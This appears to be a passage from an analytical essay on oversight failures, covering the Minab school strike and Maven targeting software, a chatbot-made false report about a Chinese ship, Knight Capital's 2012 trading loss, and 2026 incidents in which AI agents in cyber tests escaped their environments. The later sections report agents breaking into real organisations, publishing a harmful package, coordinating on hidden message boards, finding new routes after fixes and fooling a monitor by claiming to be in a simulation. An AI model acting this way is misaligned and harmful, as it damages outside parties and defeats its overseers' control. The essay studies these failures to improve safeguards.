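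The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment. A senior administration official, asked about the strike, said the United States "does not target civilians". That statement does not address the finding, because a military can fail to verify a target without meaning to hit civilians.

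### From a wall to a missile

The school stood on land that had once been part of the Guard's compound, but by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the two. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with rows marked on the ground for assembly. The school operated openly, and anyone who compared recent pictures with old ones could have seen that the site had changed.

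One American analyst did see the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official database from which staff develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, known as MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst's observation could therefore reach a commander only if somebody copied it into the database, and nobody did. The missing connection was a latent condition that did no harm at Minab until a war started.

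Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. It's unclear what these reviews involved. If a reviewer compares a record with the picture already attached to it, the two will match, and the new review may make the record look more current. A date on a target file is useful only if it shows when somebody last gathered evidence about the place.

Outdated imagery may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then, the walls had been up for two years and the playground markings were already visible from above. If the date is right, the analysts could have seen these changes in the imagery, but either missed them or did not look for them.

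In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

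Under military doctrine, each target then passes through a series of people, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each could have done a competent job on the Minab file. A lawyer who asks whether the law of war permits an attack on a Guard naval facility will generally conclude that it does. A launch crew can confirm that the missile's coordinates match the building on the order. These checks all rely on the same classification, so they would not catch an error in it. People approved the strike, which satisfies the usual definition of a human in the loop, but their approval depended on the record being correct.

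### The reviews that might have caught it

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who will be there and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Hegseth cut the combined staff of several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

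No one from the teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory. A reviewer who relied on the same database could have missed the school too, but someone whose job was to find civilians would have had more reason to look at a recent map.

Staffing would have limited what even the old team could do at short notice. If a review takes four hours, ten people working 12-hour days would need about a month to cover 1,000 targets, and one person would need 11 months. The team would have had to start early or prioritize the sites most likely to have changed. The Minab record had been wrong for years, so there was plenty of time to check it before the rush.

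Another possible safeguard was target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It's unclear whether CENTCOM used it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. If that view was common, people further along the chain could easily have assumed that someone had vetted the target.

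Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". In the Bloomberg account, the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it. Both accounts could be true, because the note concerned one building, while the warnings may have concerned the age of the data in general. Connecting the databases would get the next analyst's note to the people who need it, but it would do little to stop commanders from bypassing warnings they have seen.

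### Was AI to blame?

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) blamed human analysts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one chosen in advance, and had probably come from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search might have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

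In September, officials from the Pentagon inquiry instead emphasized that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. Palantir replied that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

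These claims conflict less than they appear to. People misclassified the site long before anyone entered it into Maven. Palantir may also be right that its software did everything the company had promised, but staff could still have relied on it for a check that it did not make. Albergotti better explains where the error came from, but he wrote before the officials' account appeared and says much less about why the error got through. He also argues that AI could have found the school, but nobody is known to have run that search, so we learn little from this about the software planners were using.

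Reports also differ on how much Maven's language model did. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that the model, Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that Claude had the narrower job of scanning and summarising documents, and that Maven itself could suggest targets. Neither account shows that Claude chose the school or misread anything about it.

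Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He also warned that staff could come to rely too heavily on the software's output and cut short their own review.

The software most clearly affected speed, which matters even if the software adds no errors of its own. If 1 target record in 1,000 is as wrong as this one, a force that strikes 100 targets has about a 90% chance of avoiding such a mistake, while a force that strikes 1,000 will make one such mistake on average. To strike ten times as many targets without making more mistakes, a force would need records or reviewers ten times as good, but CENTCOM had fewer reviewers than before.

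### How a sound tool can create a missing check

A spreadsheet will add up a column of expenses correctly even if someone has typed £900 for a £90 dinner, and nobody would expect it to catch the mistake. The limits of a system like Maven are harder to see. Because it brings together more than 150 kinds of data, a planner might reasonably suppose that it compares them and reports any disagreement. Bloomberg could not establish why CENTCOM staff believed this, but two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract.

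An example with invented numbers shows how much the misunderstanding can matter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are dangerously out of date. If the software caught 90% of them and raised no false alarms, 2 bad records would remain among the 982 without a warning, or about 1 in 500. If the software does not look for old data, all 20 remain among the 1,000, or 1 in 50. In both cases, the planner sees a target with no warning beside it.

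The belief also changes how people work. If planners know that nobody has checked the records and examine them by hand, they might find 16 of the 20. If they think the software has already checked them, they may spend the time on something else and find none. A check that people wrongly think was done can therefore be worse than one they know is missing. The Patriot crews trusted a false missile warning, but nobody says that Maven displayed a false warning or confirmed the Minab record; the staff apparently treated the absence of a warning as evidence.

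Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was possible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier. Planners will need to know how many bad records the new functions miss, or they may trust these functions too much as well.

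Commanders needed some of this information during the war. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although it could have helped others avoid mistakes in later strikes. The military had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace the review and that both could not run at once, but one of the sources disagreed. A short warning that sites in the database might have changed could have helped an officer choosing targets in April. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar warning in its files before Three Mile Island and did not send it to the plants.

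### A ship, a chatbot and a standard report

The Chinese ship case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

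The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot a question. The analyst had some intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

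Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the military then began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

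The rewriting removed the record of where the claim came from. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the following example is invented. Suppose the analyst had written, "The manifest lists industrial pumps. A chatbot thinks they could be for enriching uranium, and I have not checked." An officer who read that would probably ask for better evidence before launching an aircraft. If the AI shortened it to "The ship is carrying nuclear components", the officer could not tell that anything was missing. The shorter version is easier to read and act on, which is partly why military reports are written that way.

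The format probably also made the claim more convincing. Officers can normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in a standard report, and this one looked like any other, much as NORAD's test messages in 1980 looked like real attack warnings. People can also forward a report many times without adding any evidence. If three headquarters each pass it on, a fourth may hear about the ship from three places and take this as confirmation, although all three are relying on the same chatbot answer.

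Something similar can happen to readers of the news about this case. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other accounts all depend on CNN, which relied on four unnamed people, so these accounts add no independent evidence that the episode happened as CNN described it. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters responded to CNN's questions.

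### What stopped the boarding

The officials who stopped the operation checked the material behind the report. Reading the report more carefully would not have been enough, because a false report can be clear and consistent. They could check the material because it still existed and somebody knew where to find it. For the Minab school, the equivalent would have been to look at a new satellite picture or search for the address online.

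The accounts leave out who asked for the closer look and why. The claim itself may have helped prompt it. Nuclear components on a Chinese ship would be an extraordinary discovery, and a mistake could have led to a confrontation with China, so an official had good reason to ask how anyone knew. A Guard naval facility on a list of 1,000 Iranian targets would have seemed ordinary. Swain and Guttmann likewise expected technicians to notice large faults more often than small ones.

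The military probably had more time in both cases, too. A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots covers less than 300 nautical miles in a day, so the military could have postponed the boarding for a few hours and still found the ship. The school could not move, but the war plan called for a huge attack on the first day, and planners had to finish the target list before it began. Delaying the strike on that one target would have made very little difference to the attack, but nobody seems to have had a reason to ask for a delay.

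It is hard to say whether procedure or luck prevented the boarding. If the military routinely checked the source of such reports, it should have done so before the aircraft took off. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government used different AI tools under different safety rules and had no single standard for verifying the output. Similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

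CNN's sources also did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, so we can't judge whether a better model would have avoided the mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because China could have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. The ship continued on its commercial voyage.

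## Knight Capital, 2012, and the AI agent tests of 2026: set-up errors that outran the people in charge

The wrong record about the Minab school lay in a database for years before it did harm. A similar hidden weakness at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's computers bought and sold huge numbers of shares that no customer had asked for. Nobody had to approve each trade, so the staff were humans on the loop.

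In 2026, several AI companies found that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task by itself. As at Knight, people had made mistakes in setting up an automated system, but most of them took much longer than Knight's staff to find out.

### One server out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its main systems was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The official account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

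The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code for it. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The programmers reused Power Peg's on-switch for the new function. This was safe only if every server had the new code, because the switch would still start Power Peg on any server without it.

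Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, an old function that had once used a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked, so the server kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 each.

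From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building in an account for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it and nothing would automatically stop the trading. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions, more than 3,000 times that limit. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

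The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. If the router spread orders evenly, the share of orders going to faulty code rose from one-eighth to 100%.

| Step | What went wrong | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that Power Peg needed | A new test of the unused code |
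| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A second person to review the installation |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff did not act on 97 emails | An alert that somebody had to answer |
| After the opening | The router sent far more orders than customers had placed | An automatic comparison of orders coming in and going out |
| After the opening | Positions passed the limit | An automatic stop at the limit |
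| During the repair | Staff removed the working code with the system still trading | A rule for when to disconnect |

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event, but that would have depended on how the second technician did it. Someone who worked from the first technician's list of servers might have missed the same server, whereas comparing the code on all eight would have revealed the difference. After the market opened, the automatic stop would have been the most useful check, because it would have worked before anyone understood the fault.

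Knight had reviewed its controls many times, but none of the reviews examined what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A rule that took effect in July 2011 required brokers to control the risks of automated trading, and Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met it. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that was supposed to confirm compliance but said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar drafting error. All nine believed the firm was following the rule, but their signatures gave no protection against a router fault.

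Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, much as NORAD had in 1979, and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

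### A test environment with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computer systems, so they know which safeguards it needs. A typical exercise asks the model to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text. To measure the model's full ability, developers switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, so they rely heavily on isolating the test environment from the internet.

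Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems during these evaluations. An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the connection.

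Either company could have tested the connection before starting. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, but it is unclear from the companies' accounts which of them was supposed to confirm the isolation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain how they could have misunderstood each other. Some of Irregular's tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A connection that is a dangerous mistake in one test may therefore be deliberate in another, so someone has to record which tests are meant to have internet access.

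The belief that the environment was sealed probably weakened other safeguards too. Nobody watched these runs live, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Both omissions matter much less if a model really can't reach the outside world. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

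Anthropic had far more time to notice a problem than Knight did. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to check on it during an ordinary working day. But the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic began a wider search on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six that had led to a break-in. Checking a random tenth of the runs would have had only about a 47% chance of including at least one of those six. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

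The search also missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic wrote that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the activity either. The fastest response came from PyPI, a public software registry where one of the models had published a harmful package. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The removal stopped the package from spreading further, but Anthropic did not learn about the episode until its own review in July.

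### One contractor, several developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, had compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. A later case involved Google.

Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario. Its engineers had named a fictional company, and their usual search for real companies with that name had missed a little-known website. In a few runs, models attacked the real site. The name explains one of Anthropic's incidents but not all of them, since Anthropic says that its first three each used a different scenario. They all involved an internet connection that should not have been there.

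This was a common-cause failure across competing companies with separate security teams. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a test connected in a given year. If four developers each use a different contractor, there is about a 34% chance that at least one is affected, but only a 0.01% chance that all four are. If they share one contractor, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 either way. Sharing a contractor makes failures less frequent, but each one affects every developer, so none can spot the problem by comparing its results with the others'.

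A shared contractor also has an advantage, since one customer's discovery can protect the rest. Irregular disabled the scenario after working on the problem with one customer, and says it did so before the first public disclosure. It also waited to publish its own account until the relevant customers had commented. Waiting was considerate and probably did no harm, because the fault was already fixed, but it could be dangerous if a fault were still active elsewhere.

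Irregular worked under conditions that made mistakes hard to catch. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of normal runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Ordinary security software helps little because it flags the attacks the models are supposed to make.

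### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's most serious incident happened in July 2026, when agents in its own tests got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, not simply a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's own failure was mostly in how it handled the warnings.

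Some of those warnings were about a message board. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service they all used.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know its significance |
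| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
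| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and found that its own agents were involved |

The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had the records of the test that caused it, but neither company knew the two were connected. They worked it out on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. This was nine days after the intrusion began and about eight weeks after OpenAI's own team had seen the first signs.

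The decision on 27 June was harder to get right than it seems in hindsight. Staff had traced suspicious activity to a test in which models were supposed to act like attackers, so the alert could have looked like the test working normally. The loss of information between teams is harder to excuse. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and again in June, yet the leaders of the July response did not realise it existed. Similarly, the new shift on the Gettysburg had not heard about faults that others on the ship knew of.

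OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a summary released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was harsher, saying that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

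OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, though the company made that estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. A page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, and in June the people who received an alert let the test continue.

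### Hundreds of agents and a few people

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best independent evidence of the scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. About 1,200 joined the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In roughly five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of over 500 an hour.

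OpenAI mentions on-call staff but does not give their number, so the exact ratio of people to agents is unknown. METR's experience gives some idea of what close supervision would have required. It sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The three had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If each took an hour to read, they would have needed 54 eight-hour days. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

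METR's review focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and its terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI.

Knight's failure shows that the number of people is only part of the problem. Its staff had only one router to deal with and knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but they took about 45 minutes to stop it, partly because the firm had given them no guidance on when to disconnect.

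### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the position in June, when a test could continue while the meaning of an alert was still unclear. Thirty minutes would have been quick enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted days, but at its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time.

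OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It was still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By 31 August it had restarted internal and external tests, with software that can block a model's action, end the test and alert a person. Anthropic says it has asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to watch runs as they happen and to tell the model plainly what it may attack. It also asked them to check that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere. Some training environments remained paused until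 people could review them.

In the spring, before any of this came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It now says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Knight's compliance reviews had a similar gap. Capable people at both firms worked hard on controls but did not examine the system that failed.

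Irregular says it is expanding its manual review of what models do and has set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It plans to check the names in its scenarios before each run, since someone could register a matching website after a scenario is written. It also plans to publish proposed industry standards. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees as well as transcripts. The investigation may show who was responsible for checking the connection, which is unclear from the companies' accounts.

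### Where the likeness to Knight fails

Knight's router repeated one fault millions of times. The trading stopped when staff disconnected the router, and the fault could not return after they removed the old code. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed exactly what went wrong in 2012.

The agents chose new actions when old ones stopped working. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route and started a new board. Repairing one known fault would have been enough for Knight's servers, but it kept OpenAI's agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed. The agents also shared their discoveries with one another, so someone who examined one run at a time would have missed much of what they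 were doing.

Unlike a server, an agent can also detect that something is wrong, but it may not stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model identified its target as real and stopped unprompted. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. In another incident, a model identified the company it was attacking as real but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

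These findings changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. It later decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It still thinks sealed environments would have prevented the incidents. That is reasonable for those four cases, but OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

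Unlike Power Peg, an agent can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the transcripts of its three original incidents, and the software missed the one in which the model had published the harmful package. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the software treated this as true. It relied on evidence from the agent it was supposed to check, which is the same mistake a commander makes by reading only the recommendation.

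## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's monitoring software relied on information from the agent it was checking, much as the admiral who agreed that the Vincennes could fire relied on information from the ship itself. The table compares the cases to show how far such similarities extend. It omits routine carrier landings because they are not a single event. Choosing the first error in each case is partly a matter of judgement, since an investigator can nearly always find an earlier one.

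| Case | First error, and how long it lay there | Who already knew | Why that did not help | Time at the end | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Training that led crews to cut emergency water; exposed 18 months earlier | Engineers at the manufacturer | Their memo waited between departments | About 100 minutes | The crew | They restored cooling too late |
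| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in the live system; minutes | Nobody | – | Under 30 minutes | Duty staff | They checked the sensors |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip; six days | Nobody understood the first fault | – | Under 30 minutes | Duty officers | They compared screens and sensors |
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Satellites took sunlight for missiles; minutes | Nobody | – | About 23 minutes | Petrov, his superiors | Petrov judged the alarm false |
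| Vincennes, 1988 | One misleading transponder reply; minutes | Another ship's crew judged the aircraft non-hostile | They did so only seconds before the launch | Under a minute | The captain's adviser | He did not look at the altitude |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Headquarters abolished a coordinating post; over two years | An AWACS controller knew of the helicopters | He never handed them over | About 8 minutes | The AWACS crew | Nobody warned the pilots |
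| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Criteria for missiles too broad; since before the war | Testers | The Army neither fixed the fault nor trained for it | About a minute | The battery crew | They lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track; probably minutes | Nobody, as far as is known | – | None once the launchers were ready | Headquarters | It ordered them ready |
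| Knight Capital, 2012 | Untested change to old code; seven years | Staff had 97 emails | Nobody treated them as alerts | About 45 minutes | The technology team | Their repair spread the fault |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Intermittent IFF fault; weeks | Earlier watches | Nobody told the new shift | Enough, investigators said | The captain and his watch team | Nobody objected |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated target record; about nine years | An analyst | The note sat in an unconnected tool | Days | Planners and commanders | Nobody is known to have checked the site |
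| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified cargo; unknown | Nobody | – | Probably hours | Officials | They examined the source |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | An open internet connection; up to seven months | Nobody | – | 10 to 34 hours a run | Anyone watching live | Nobody was watching |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Agents shared a message board; about eight weeks | Two groups of staff | The response leaders did not know its significance | Days | On-call staff | They let the test continue |

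### How the errors got through

In several cases a warning existed but did not reach whoever could have acted on it. Examples are the engineers' memo before Three Mile Island, the Gettysburg's IFF faults, OpenAI's message board and Minab. On Minab, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that an analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school. Anthropic's tests do not fit this pattern, because neither company knew about the connection.

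Moving a warning to the right place may not be enough. According to CNN's sources, other warnings about old Iranian records did reach commanders, who bypassed them.

In even more rows, checkers relied on a single source. The Three Mile Island crew trusted one gauge, the people approving the Minab strike trusted one record, and the F-15 pilots depended on the AWACS for information about the helicopters. Knight differs because its main problem was that nobody compared the servers.

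People also assumed that somebody else had checked. The AWACS crew is the clearest example, followed by Anthropic and its contractor, and the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The Los Angeles Times reported that CENTCOM did vet targets before the war with Iran, but this does not establish that anyone vetted the school. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not assume this. They did their own IFF check and knew they were short of information.

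The crews on the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries had little time for doubt. But in eight of the fourteen rows, the first error had been there for weeks or longer, so the last few minutes were seldom the only chance to find it. Sometimes the right repair had to start much earlier. The Los Angeles Times reports that when the military began updating several thousand old target records for North Korea in 2017, the critical ones took more than a year. CENTCOM could have checked one school in the last week of February 2026, but it could not have updated its whole database.

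### The differences that mattered

Advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped in some cases and done harm in others. The Vincennes's consoles showed the correct altitude, and NORAD's sensors correctly showed nothing. Patriot misclassified the Tornado, and the Soviet satellites' warning was false. At Minab, the problem was what staff inferred when Maven flagged no problem.

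It also mattered whether people could reverse the first step. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines and then shut them down, and the aircraft sent towards the Chinese ship could turn round. Both responses began before anyone had established the facts, but left time to do so. A missile cannot be recalled after launch. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, but only at a loss.

Joint practice distinguishes the cases less well. The AWACS crew was on its first day together and the Gettysburg had spent little time with its strike group, while carrier deck crews practise constantly. But the operators at Three Mile Island were doing what they had practised when they cut off the water. Practice helps people handle the situations it covers but can make them quicker to do the wrong thing in others.

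Independent evidence best separates the cases in the table where people averted the harm from those where they did not. In three of the four cases where they averted it, people compared the claim with something from a different source. In the fourth, Petrov had nothing to compare it with. But having the evidence was not enough, because somebody also needed a reason to look at it before acting. The Vincennes's adviser had it on the console in front of him, and recent pictures of the Minab school were on sale.

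### Operations in which nothing went wrong

Four successes and ten failures cannot show how often any of these conditions leads to disaster. Investigators chose the failures because of how they ended, and they rarely count the days when the same conditions did no harm.

In an invented example, a navy runs 1,000 patrols and has ten accidents, six of them after a shift change at which nobody mentioned a fault. If shifts fail to mention a fault on 600 patrols, the accident rate is 1% with or without the omission, so there is no sign that the omission raises the risk. If they fail to mention one on only 100 patrols, the rate is 6% with the omission and about 0.4% without it. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether the omission raises the risk.

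Some of the real conditions were common. Ships across the fleet had the Gettysburg's IFF problem. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. Old target records were also common. A former senior intelligence official says in the Los Angeles Times story that in the mid-2010s some of those for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Nobody has published how many strikes based on such records hit their intended targets.

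The inquiries can still be right about their own cases. But even if a warning would have helped the Gettysburg's new shift, we can learn very little from that about how much safer better handovers would make a ship.

### Knowing how it ended

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started research on this bias. Students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group did not learn the ending. Each of the other four groups read a different ending as fact, so three of the four read a false one.

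Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. Across all the events, the reported ending seemed likelier in all 24 comparisons, by an average of about 11 percentage points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a seven-point relevance scale, the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 4.3 among students given no ending, 5.8 among those told of a British victory and 4.1 among those told of a Gurkha one.

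Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the reported ending still gained about 9 points. He asked another 94 to answer as other students would have, and those who knew an ending again rated it about 9 points higher than those who did not. This second task is close to what investigators do when they ask what a captain should have realised.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Two failures are not a good reason to dismiss hindsight bias, since hundreds of other papers have studied it in settings that include medical diagnosis, but the exact size of the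 effect is uncertain.

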